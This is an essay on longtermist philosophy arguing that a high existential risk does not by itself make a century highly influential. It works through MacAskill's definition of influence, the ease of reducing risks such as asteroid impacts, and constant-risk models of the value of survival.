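# Why high existential risk does not by itself make a period highly influential

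## What it means for a period to be dangerous and to be influential

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A century in which this risk is very high may still give the people living in it little influence over the long-run future, because the likelihood of a catastrophe is different from how much good anyone can do about it. Many people who study existential risk think it is higher this century than ever before, and several of them infer that this century is unusually important, in that people alive now can do more for the long-run future than people at other times can. Writers often make this inference without comment because the step seems so small.

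### From danger to importance

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued from danger to influence in *Pale blue dot* (1994). He listed dangers that humans had recently created, among them nuclear weapons, global warming and biological warfare combined with molecular biology, and remarked that no earlier species had been able to wipe itself out. "Our leverage on the future is high just now," he concluded. His argument also relied on a way to escape the danger. The technology that can destroy humanity, he thought, also makes it possible for the first time to leave the planet, and self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect the species from a disaster on any one of them. He imagined civilisations on many planets entering a "time of perils" that some survive and others do not. Philosophers now use the phrase for the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk is high now and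 will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited dangerous period.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made similar claims several times. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from the book *Reasons and Persons*, wrote that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history. Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, called the present the "hinge of history" and said that humanity, if it acts wisely in the next few centuries, will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit (2017), in *On What Matters, Volume Three*, wrote that what now matters most is how people respond to risks to humanity's survival. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose definitions much of the later debate uses, points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) that Parfit asserts the claim in his written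 work without arguing for it. Parfit gave one argument in a 2015 talk in Oxford, where he said that a large asteroid could end human history and that settling other planets would guard against that and much else, so the time before people do so is the most dangerous.

The fullest statement of the view is in *The Precipice*, where Ord (2020) puts existential risk at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and about one in six for the present century. Ord calls this level unsustainable. At one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Either humanity reduces the risk or it destroys itself, so the dangerous period ends within a few centuries. He infers that people today live in the most important era of human history.

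Ord's one in six is a *risk level*, the probability of existential catastrophe in a given period, usually a century, for those who reach it. The models in this literature write it as *r*. Ord counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys other possible definitions, which differ, for instance, in whether they measure the loss in expected value or in potential. Most of the models count only extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* does so, and assumes that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. This simplifies the mathematics, but a reader can't use Ord's figure as the chance of extinction in such a model, because it also covers disasters that leave people alive.

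Longtermism underlies all of these claims. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, describes it as a moral outlook that takes the vast possible future seriously and considers how the chance of altering it for good should guide action now. MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* uses a stronger version, in which an action's value depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future. Longtermism explains why anyone would measure a century's importance by its effect on later ones, but it doesn't specify which century has the most effect. MacAskill wrote the post partly because the longtermists he knew so often believed both that the far future matters most and that the present is the most influential time, although neither belief implies the other. They gave the second belief a probability above 10%, and in many cases above 30%.

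### MacAskill's definition of influence

Words like "important" and "critical" are too vague to test, so MacAskill replaced them with a quantity. MacAskill's chapter defines the *influentialness* of a time, or *influence* for short, as how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. In the 2019 post, the more influential of two dates is the one at which you would choose to give a longtermist an extra unit of resources, if the recipient had to use it for direct work.

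The definition leaves out investment because MacAskill wants to know whether altruists should spend now or save. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the value of investing counted toward influence, an early generation could nearly always be more influential than a later one by investing its money for the later one to spend. Excluding investment lets him ask whether present opportunities are good enough to beat that growth.

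On this definition, a period can be full of momentous events and still offer each person in it little influence. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* gives the example that the twentieth century may have mattered more to history than the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have been able to do more in the seventeenth because it had about a fifth as many people. Influence can also differ between people alive at the same time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic has no access to whatever opportunities exist to safeguard the future, so MacAskill suggests that, strictly, influence belongs to a person at a particular time.

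A period's influence also depends on what people know at the time. If a hunter-gatherer could have redirected the whole of human history but had no means of finding this out, MacAskill calls the moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good. By contrast, someone who in 1910 knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics had great influence, even if they chose not to use it.

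A period's influence depends on what someone living in it could achieve with a little more money or time, given what they understand. A high level of risk therefore does not by itself make a period influential.

### What the time of perils argument needs besides danger

MacAskill grants that a time of perils could make the present highly influential, but only if three other conditions hold, which he lists in both the post and the chapter.

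MacAskill writes that if later periods are even more dangerous, they might matter even more than today. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believes the present period is the most dangerous humanity will ever encounter. But that period may last for centuries, and in *The Precipice* he expects the risk to be higher in the next century than in this one, and higher again after that, if humanity's power keeps outgrowing its wisdom. The risk could then peak a hundred years or more from now. Someone deciding whether to spend money now or leave it to people in 2150 therefore learns little from knowing that both dates fall within the most dangerous period.

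Danger gives a philanthropist one reason to spend early, since savings do no good if nobody survives to spend them. MacAskill accepts this, but the model of philanthropic timing he borrows from the economist Philip Trammell треats extinction risk and influence separately. The yearly chance of extinction is part of the discount rate, the rate at which the model marks down later spending, and influence is another term. A high risk of extinction can therefore favour spending early even when the available opportunities are ordinary.

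Risk may also be high and stay high, in which case humanity can't expect a long future, and MacAskill concludes that the grounds for thinking it enormously valuable to reduce extinction risk "fall away". Estimates of the loss from extinction often depend on the unstated assumption that risk won't stay high. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, calculated that extinction would prevent the lives of some 500 trillion people, and that the stakes were therefore a million times greater than in a nuclear war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. He assumed a steady population, lifetimes of about a hundred years and ten million years of survival. For humanity to last ten million years (100,000 centuries) on average, at a constant level of risk, the risk would have to be about one in 100,000 per century. The 500 trillion figure is therefore incompatible with a risk of one in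 six for every century to come.

A period of high extinction risk is highly influential only if people can do an unusual amount about the risk, a qualification MacAskill regards as decisive. If nobody could reduce the risk, the time of perils would be of historical interest but would have no bearing on how anyone should act. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* states the condition a little differently, requiring that efforts to reduce the risk be unusually cost-effective, perhaps because so few people are making them.

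Parfit wrote that humans are discovering how they could respond to the risks, and Ord argues that because human action causes the greatest risks, human action can address them. I don't think they are wrong, but their claims are about humanity as a whole. If all governments agreed to destroy their nuclear weapons, the danger from those weapons would vanish. But one more researcher or one more million dollars might not bring such an agreement noticeably closer, and influence in MacAskill's sense depends on how much difference that additional person or money makes.

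### Influence as a product

These qualifications fit into one line of multiplication:

influence through risk reduction = fall in risk per unit of resources × value of the survival gained

The *reducibility* of the risk is how much it falls per unit of resources. The value of the survival gained depends mostly on *later risk*, the risk level in the periods that follow. Models usually express this value in units of *v*, the value of one century of human existence at today's level. Where a safe era follows the danger, *V_safe* is the expected value of that era if humanity reaches it. The present century's risk level is not a factor in the product, so it can matter only by changing reducibility or the value of survival.

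A century can be much more dangerous than another but less influential, as two imaginary centuries illustrate. In century A, existential risk is 20%, and it stays at that level in every later century. In century B, it is 2% and then drops to 0.1% per century.

| | Century A | Century B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 20% | 2% |
| Fall in risk from one unit of resources | 0.01 percentage points | 0.005 percentage points |
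| Value of surviving the century | 5*v* | 1,000*v* |
| Influence through risk reduction | 0.0005*v* | 0.05*v* |

Century A is ten times as dangerous as century B, and a unit of resources lowers the risk there by twice as many percentage points. Century B is still a hundred times as influential, because its survivors can expect a much longer future. If century A also led into a safe era worth 1,000*v*, a unit of resources would do twice as much good in century A as in century B.

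The multiplication works only if the fall in risk is measured in percentage points, and writers do not always measure it that way. An *absolute reduction* takes a number of points off the risk, so a reduction of one point takes 20% to 19%. A *fractional reduction*, written *f*, takes off a share of the existing risk, so *f* = 10% takes 20% to 18% but takes only a fifth of a point off a 2% risk. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether danger seems to matter. If a given effort always removes the same share of the risk, it removes more points in a more dangerous century, which gives some support to the inference from danger to influence. That advantage disappears if the effort removes the same number of points at any level of risk.

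The product also treats the reduction as confined to one century. An action may keep the risk lower for longer, and its *persistence* is how long it does so. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses the word similarly, factoring the value of any state of affairs into its average value per unit of time and how long it lasts. The product also covers only influence that works through survival. People may be able to shape the long-run future by other means, such as fixing the values that later generations hold, and a complete measure of influence would include those too.

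### What Parfit meant by the hinge of history

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) doubts that MacAskill is testing the same claim that Parfit and others made. MacAskill tests whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. This assumes that humanity survives, since only a species that lasts can have so many members. Mogensen points out the odd result that people who knew they lived at the hinge of history in this sense would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction in their own century, because they would know that it was not going to happen. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is especially uncertain and lowering the risk is especially urgent, so on this view MacAskill is at least testing a different claim.

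MacAskill says he is not interpreting Parfit, but he thinks Parfit would accept that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people today are among the most influential ever. Mogensen proposes a simpler fix, requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Someone who sees a serious chance of extinction soon can accept that.

The repair undermines one of MacAskill's main arguments against the hinge of history. He reasons that, before considering the evidence, people should treat themselves as random members of the whole human population. With a trillion trillion people to come, the starting probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Mogensen replies that when the size of the population is uncertain, one has to average that probability over the possible sizes, and the small ones dominate the average. A 10% chance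 that the present 7.7 billion people are the last is enough to raise the figure to at least one in about 77,000, roughly thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it does little to show that a dangerous period is a highly influential one. The extra probability comes from futures in which nobody follows the present generation. People in those futures rank high more easily because they have fewer others to compare with, and they have hardly any long-run future to improve.

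Mogensen also finds parts of the definition of influence unclear. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, yet seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and the two are hard to distinguish. It is also unclear whether an influential time is one when direct spending does a lot of good, or one when it does much more good than investing would. The comparison with investing is what matters when choosing between spending and saving, because direct spending could do a lot of good at a time when investing would do just as much.

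A high level of risk does not by itself make a period influential. This is clear from the product in MacAskill's definition. Parfit's meaning combines uncertain survival with the urgency of lowering the risk, which depends on what action can achieve. A high risk level establishes only the uncertainty. In the passage from 2011, Parfit bases the urgency on the further beliefs that acting wisely will bring humanity through, that the dangerous period will end, and that a vast future could follow. One could drop the urgency and call any sufficiently dangerous time a hinge of history, but the label would no longer give anyone a reason to act. Mogensen himself emphasizes the belief that the danger will end, writing in a forum comment that the case for longtermism arguably depends to a considerable extent on some form of the time of perils hypothesis being true.

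## How far people can lower the risk

How far people can lower a risk depends on whether they know about it, whether they can do anything about it, and how much of the easy work others have already done. The size of the risk doesn't determine any of these. A risk may stay the same for centuries while people go from having no means of reducing it to having quite good ones.

The size of a risk limits how much people can reduce it. If the risk from some cause is one in a million, even a perfect defence lowers existential risk by at most one in a million. A greater risk allows a larger absolute reduction, but a unit of resources won't necessarily achieve a larger reduction.

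### A prehistoric population crash

The human lineage may once have come close to dying out. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new statistical method called FitCoal in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. They concluded that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. Zimmer (2023) reports in the New York Times that they estimated 98.7% of the ancestral population was lost at the start, and that they pointed to a drastic change in the climate as the cause. The people of the time could not have stopped the climate from changing or known that their species might soon die out.

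The lineage survived this period of 1,170 centuries, which suggests that the risk per century was far below the one in six that Ord gives for the present century. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving the whole period would be about one in 130,000, and at 0.1% it would be about 31%. Survival is weak evidence, though, because anyone able to ask the question must descend from survivors, whatever the odds were.

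Other geneticists think the crash never happened. FitCoal uses the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants in a sample are rare, common or in between, and quite different population histories can produce nearly the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with only a mild decline whose spectrum closely matched that of a severe crash. FitCoal still showed a sharp crash when they ran it on this history, while two other methods gave roughly the right result. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that Hu and colleagues had detected the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from the most closely related African groups less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient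 Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it.

Several of the original researchers have since defended the result. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their history without a crash. FitCoal recovered the crash from data simulated with one, while mushi did not. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), in *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence*, reports that the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove the oddity. But the simulations with a crash don't address the complaint that FitCoal also produces a crash from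 data without one. The finding about mushi's accuracy is a better reply, since an error in the history mushi produced could have distorted the test.

Even if the population crash happened, it may not have threatened every human ancestor. The anthropologist John Hawks describes newer models in which modern humans descend from two populations that separated around 1.5 million years ago and merged around 300,000 years ago. In one model, the population that contributed most of today's ancestry went through a bottleneck soon after the split, while the other was larger and more stable. The archaeologist Nick Ashton told Smithsonian Magazine that many sites in Africa and Eurasia date to the period of the proposed crash, which suggests that it affected only a limited group (*Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*).

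Even if the crash was real and threatened everyone, it would be an imperfect example of a danger that nobody could reduce. Nobody could affect the climate, but the risk of extinction also depended on how many people lived through it, and individuals may have affected that number without knowing it. In a population of 1,280 breeding adults, a family that raised two more children made a noticeable difference to the size of the next generation, and a store of food that got one band through a drought might have mattered more to the survival of the species than any gift of food does today.

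### The same asteroids in 1600 and now

MacAskill compares people today with a well-educated European living in 1600, who did not know about most of the existential risks of the time, such as asteroid collisions and supervolcanic eruptions. Educated Europeans still believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw gave rise to mice, so they were in a poor position to work out what might kill everyone. MacAskill puts the chance of a large asteroid collision, without any human action, at about one in a hundred million per year, or one in a million per century. There is no reason to think the chance was much different in 1600, but even someone who knew about these risks then could have done nothing to reduce them.

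Astronomers have since changed how far people can lower the risk from asteroids, without changing how often asteroids cross the Earth's path. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives 874 found and an estimated 50 left to find, so the search is about 95% complete. For asteroids larger than 140 metres, which can destroy a city, it gives 11,373 found and about 14,000 left, so about 45% have been found. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put that share lower, at about 40%, in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). MacAskill writes that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres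 across, so the search is most complete for the asteroids most likely to cause extinction.

An asteroid survey first changes the probability that people should assign to an impact, not the asteroid's path. Astronomers could not at first exclude a collision with the asteroid Apophis in 2068, but radar observations in March 2021 helped to rule out that and every other remaining impact scenario. According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), the uncertainty about where Apophis will be when it passes in 2029 shrank from hundreds of kilometres to a few. The observations did not make anyone safer, because Apophis was going to miss anyway. If the radar had shown that it was going to hit, the estimated risk would have jumped, but people would have been better off because they would have had decades to act.

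An asteroid survey lowers the actual risk only if people act on what it finds. MacAskill values such information by how much it improves decisions. If the right decision is worth one unit of value, and new evidence would raise someone's chance of making it from 60% to 80%, the evidence is worth up to 0.2 units. By the same reasoning, a survey is worth more if people can respond to a warning by deflecting the asteroid, evacuating the region or stockpiling food.

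Asteroid deflection has had one full test. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet 151 metres across that circles a larger asteroid. The impact shortened the moonlet's orbit by about 33 minutes, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). ESA's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images show that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the moonlet. The test proved that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's motion by a measurable amount. It is weaker evidence that people could prevent an existential catastrophe, because an asteroid ten kilometres across has nearly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. No deflection system is ready for use, even against small asteroids.

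Asteroid impact is a small risk that people can reduce, and they can measure their progress by counting the asteroids they find. It also shows how reducibility can fall as the work goes on. If NASA's present estimate of the total is right, more than 700 kilometre-sized asteroids were still undiscovered in 1998, compared with about 50 now, so a telescope of the same power has about a fourteenth as many left to find. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) likewise describes large undiscovered objects as increasingly rare. Risk and reducibility have fallen together here, as we would expect if the inference from danger to influence were sound.

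The size of a risk also limits how much people can lower it. Eliminating the natural asteroid risk would lower existential risk this century by at most one in a million, and by less if some people would survive the impact. MacAskill thinks many would, since many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and widespread than any other large animal. Removing a thousandth of a one-in-six risk would lower existential risk by more than 160 times as much. Whether anyone could do that for the cost of a sky survey depends on the larger risk's causes and can't be inferred from its size.

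Since 1600, existential danger and people's ability to reduce it have often risen together because the same growth in knowledge produced both. Physics, for example, underlies both nuclear weapons and asteroid tracking. But the two did not always rise at the same time. MacAskill notes that researchers developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, decades after nuclear weapons existed. Someone trying to lower the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1960 therefore faced a real danger but had a poor understanding of how it might kill everyone. MacAskill also notes that even in 1970 people could do little about risks from synthetic biology or misaligned artificial intelligence.

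### When a defence adds to the danger

Some attempts to lower a risk may raise it. *High risk, low reward* reports Ord's argument that research into asteroid deflection could be a bad idea, because technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Companies might use it for mining and armed forces as a weapon, and Ord thinks those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

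The low natural risk strengthens this worry. If that risk is one in a million per century, and a deflection system removed all of it, the system would still make humanity less safe if the chance of someone using it to cause a catastrophe was more than one in a million per century. It would be hard to show that the chance of misuse was below that. The argument is weaker against surveys, which do not give anyone the means to move an asteroid. People could also search first and build a deflector only if they find a threat, which is reasonable as long as the warning is likely to come early enough.

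Thorstad uses the asteroid case to argue that safety research can add risk. More labour with existing technology can help, for instance by stockpiling food, but it cannot remove the asteroid risk. Full protection needs new technology, which may carry risks of its own. Reducibility should therefore be measured by the net effect of a unit of resources, which can be negative even when people understand the danger well.

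### A model in log-odds

A simple model gives one way in which reducibility could depend on the risk level. It is an illustration, and no measurement of real risk-reduction efforts supports its exact shape. If the risk level is *r*, the odds of survival are (1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 50% the odds are 1, and at 1% they are 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

*L* = ln((1 − *r*)/*r*)

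Suppose one unit of effort always adds the same small amount, *k*, to the log-odds of survival. This is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor, which is about 1.105 when *k* = 0.1. Solving for the risk gives *r* = 1/(1 + e^*L*), and the slope of this curve is −*r*(1 − *r*). So for small *k*,

fall in risk ≈ *k* × *r*(1 − *r*)

| Risk level | Fall in risk for small *k* | Exact fall when *k* = 0.1 |
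|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099*k* | 0.094 percentage points |
| One in six | 0.139*k* | 1.34 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25*k* | 2.50 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.0099*k* | 0.104 percentage points |

Effort to lower existential risk achieves the most when the risk is 50%, and very little when it is close to 0% or 100%. A plausible reason is that when catastrophe is almost certain, there are probably many separate failures that would each be enough to cause it, so fixing one leaves the rest. When survival is almost certain, people have already dealt with most of the ways to fail. Between these extremes, one more improvement has a fair chance of deciding the outcome.

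A century with a 99% risk is 99 times as dangerous as one with a 1% risk, yet a unit of effort lowers the risk by about the same amount in both. But most of the estimates that philosophers discuss are well below 50%, and in that range the model supports inferring greater influence from greater danger. On Ord's estimates of 1% for the twentieth century and one in six for this one, a unit of effort with the same *k* would lower the risk about 14 times as much in this century as in the last.

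Thorstad raises the possibility that halving a risk of 20% is harder than halving a risk of 2%, so it might be fairer to compare going from 20% to 19% with going from 2% to 1%. In the model, which measures effort in log-odds, the two halvings take nearly equal effort, 0.81 and 0.70. Going from 20% to 19% takes only 0.064, about an eleventh of what it takes to go from 2% to 1%. If the model is right, lowering the risk by a percentage point takes much less effort when the risk is 20% than when it is 2%, but this doesn't show how valuable each reduction is.

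All of this assumes that *k* is the same at every risk level, and there is little reason to expect that. In 1600 *k* was zero for asteroid impacts, and it may be negative for a deflection programme that is open to misuse. *k* also depends on how many people are already working on the risk. If an obvious danger attracts large budgets, early spending will probably go to the best opportunities and leave less useful ones for later donors, which lowers *k*. But *k* could also rise if fear makes governments accept measures they would otherwise refuse. A fourteenfold fall in *k* between the twentieth century and this one would cancel the whole advantage of the higher risk.

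The formula also goes wrong when part of the risk is beyond anyone's control. Suppose there is a 90% chance that something unstoppable destroys humanity, and independently a 10% chance of a catastrophe that people can work to prevent. The total risk is 91%, and applying the formula to that total gives a fall in risk of 0.082*k* per unit of effort. But effort reduces only the preventable risk, and this helps only if the unstoppable disaster doesn't happen, which has a 10% chance. The true fall is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × *k*, or 0.009*k*, about a ninth as much. The unstoppable risk therefore makes it less useful to work on the preventable one.

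Uncertainty about the risk level causes a similar error. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Their overall estimate is 50%, where the model gives the highest reducibility, 0.25*k*. But a unit of effort achieves only 0.0099*k* at either 1% or 99%, so that is also the average. Someone confident that the risk is close to 50% should expect the same effort to reduce it about 25 times as much. Readers cannot tell from a headline estimate of existential risk which of these views its author holds.

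The smooth curve can also mislead when a defence works only once it is complete, as with a deflection system or a treaty that needs a set number of votes. A small contribution then usually has no effect, but occasionally it completes the defence. If people don't know how close they are to the threshold, averaging over the possibilities may still give a smooth curve, but not necessarily this one. No finite shift in log-odds can produce certainty either, whereas people can finish searching a limited number of asteroids. The approximation also holds only for small changes. At a risk of 50%, a shift of *k* = 2 lowers the risk by 38 percentage points, but the formula gives 50.

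### Whether ignorance makes a risk harder to reduce

In his comparison with 1600, MacAskill counts ignorance as one reason people then had little influence. Mogensen objects that ignorance need not reduce how much good someone can do in expectation, and may only reduce how much they know about it. Someone whose pocket holds the key to a locked medicine cabinet can save a patient whether or not they know the key is there.

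The dispute depends on whose probabilities we use to calculate expected good. If we use those of people at the time, then someone in 1600 could do little expected good about risks that nobody had thought of. But MacAskill explicitly uses our own probabilities, and people today know a great deal about what would have helped in 1600. By that standard, some of the options open to an educated European may have been very valuable, even though nobody then could have identified them. Mogensen finds the same difficulty with moral knowledge. MacAskill counts moral progress as the most important reason why people have more influence now, but a person with mistaken values could still have done the best thing available, even if they were less likely to choose it.

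Mogensen, crediting a referee and Ben Eggleston, suggests that MacAskill could respond by measuring a past person's influence as the good they would have done if they had tried to do the most good. We would use the person's own beliefs to work out which action they would have chosen, then use our beliefs to estimate how much good it would do. On this measure ignorance does reduce influence, because it leads people to choose worse actions. Mogensen still finds the measure awkward because the definition of influence covers only direct spending. We would have to imagine people who want to do as much good as possible specifically by spending now, which is a strange aim to attribute to anyone.

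To decide whether to spend or save, MacAskill suggests thinking of possible recipients, somewhat cold-heartedly, as machines for turning resources into good outcomes. It matters little that a recipient could do something wonderful if they will never think of it. So when judging how reducible existential risk is, a donor needs to know how far it would fall given what recipients would actually do with the money.

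On either view, people in 1600 could not have lowered the risk from asteroids, because even perfect knowledge would not have given them a spacecraft. The two views differ on the prehistoric crash. If Hu and colleagues are right about it, people who had never thought about extinction would still have used extra food to keep their children alive, which was probably among the best things anyone could have done for the survival of the species. They did not need to understand the risk to reduce it. Most ways of lowering the risks that concern Ord do require some understanding, since few people would monitor new pathogens or track asteroids without some idea of what they were guarding against.

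People today also have large gaps in their knowledge. MacAskill lists several, including how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one, and how to forecast more than a few years ahead. If later generations fill these gaps, they may be able to lower existential risk more than people today can with the same resources, even if they live in a safer century. But people today could instead have the advantage, since a risk that is easy to prevent now may be very hard to control once a dangerous technology has spread.

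## What survival is worth if the danger continues

The value of lowering a risk depends on what comes after survival. In the simplest case, the danger never goes away, and people who survive a century at 20% risk face the same risk in the next, as do their descendants in every later century. A high risk then makes survival worth less, because the future is likely to be short. But a high risk also leaves more to remove, so whether it makes risk reduction more valuable depends on which effect is larger.

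### The constant-risk model

Several people had argued that lowering existential risk is overwhelmingly important morally. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, replied with a simple model in which the value of lowering this risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Ord did not publish the manuscript, but Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, set out much of the algebra. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, developed the model further and credited it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski (the same person as Sittler).

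The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk, *r*. It also counts only extinction. Humanity gains the value of a century only by surviving it, so the expected value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

There is a short way to add this up. Because all centuries are alike, people who survive this one will have the same prospects as people have now, which are worth *V*. The value of the future is therefore the chance of surviving this century times the value of this century plus *V*:

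*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*. Thorstad uses 20% as his example of a high risk. That is close to Ord's estimate, and to the median estimate of 19% that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave for human extinction by 2100.

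If humanity survives this century, it gains the century as well as the future that follows, so survival is worth *v* + *V*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. When the risk *r* is 20%, that is 5*v*.

The risk works like a discount rate. A risk of 20% per century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year, far below the rates of several per cent that economists often apply to the harms of climate change. But it removes most of the long-run future. By Sittler's formula, half of the future's expected length falls within the first 69 centuries at a risk of 1% per century, and within about the first three at 20%. *High risk, low reward* points out that opponents of longtermism could therefore give the far future little weight without claiming that later people matter less.

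### Why the size of the risk cancels out

Suppose an action lowers the risk in this century only, by an absolute amount *d*. It adds *d* to the chance of survival, so it is worth *d* × *v*/*r*. A fractional reduction *f* takes *f* × *r* off the risk, so its value is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human existence, the same as halving a risk of 2%, because the risk level cancels out of the calculation.

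| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk | Value of removing 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.005*v* |
| One in six | 6*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.006*v* |
| 2% | 50*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.05*v* |
| 0.2% | 500*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 0.1*v* | 1*v* |

When the risk is high, people saved this century soon face the same danger again. At 20% per century, they have only about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. When the risk is low, survival is worth a great deal, but humanity would probably have survived anyway. Ord writes, in a passage Sittler quotes, that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*.

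Ord thought this was a reasonable answer. Halving the risk this century might mean giving up new technologies or living with much stronger security and surveillance, and gaining half a century of civilisation would roughly justify those sacrifices. The result covers only reductions that last one century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to longer-lasting reductions.

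Each percentage point of risk reduction is worth less when the risk is high. The last column of the table shows a 200-fold difference between a risk of 20% and one of 0.1%. In the log-odds model described earlier, a small unit of effort lowers the risk by *k* × *r*(1 − *r*). Multiplying this by the value of survival, *v*/*r*, gives *k*(1 − *r*)*v*, which is 0.99*kv* at a risk of 1% and 0.83*kv* at one in six. The effort is worth slightly less in the more dangerous world, where it removes about 14 times as much risk but survival is worth about 17 times less.

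All of this depends on the present risk and the later risk being equal. Sittler begins with separate symbols for them, and it is worth keeping them apart:

value of a fractional reduction = *f* × present risk × *v*/later risk

Higher risk this century raises the value of acting, and only higher risk in later centuries lowers it. If someone decides that this century is twice as dangerous as they thought, but doesn't change their view of later centuries, they should think it twice as valuable to remove a tenth of this century's risk. Thorstad's argument therefore applies to people who think the risk is high now and will stay high. Someone who expects the risk to fall can accept the algebra and still think this century is important because of its danger.

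The model compares whole histories, some permanently dangerous and others permanently safe. Within a single history, if the risk is the same in every century, a given fractional reduction is worth *fv* in all of them. The model therefore also can't be used to identify which period of that history is the most influential.

### If later centuries are worth more

Later centuries may be more valuable because more people are alive or because they live longer and better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If value grows linearly, the tenth century is worth 10*v*, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. If it grows quadratically, the tenth century is worth 100*v*, and the same reduction is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might occur if humanity settled the stars in every direction at a steady speed.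 The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk in every century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* | 60.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* | 73,505*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* | about 75 million *v* |

Growth makes lowering the risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. With linear growth, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. With quadratic growth, it is worth about 11,000 times as much.

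This happens because growth moves most of the value into later centuries, which people are unlikely to reach if the risk is high. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 98% if the risk is 0.2% per century and 11% if it is 20%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 82% at the lower risk and about one in five billion at the higher. A permanently dangerous world therefore loses far more value if later centuries are worth thousands of times as much as this one than if all centuries are worth the same.

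Growth can also make one period more influential than another when both are equally dangerous. With linear growth and a constant risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5*v*. If humanity survives to the tenth century, counting ours as the first, the same reduction in that century's risk would be worth 1.4*v*, because the future it protects would be more valuable.

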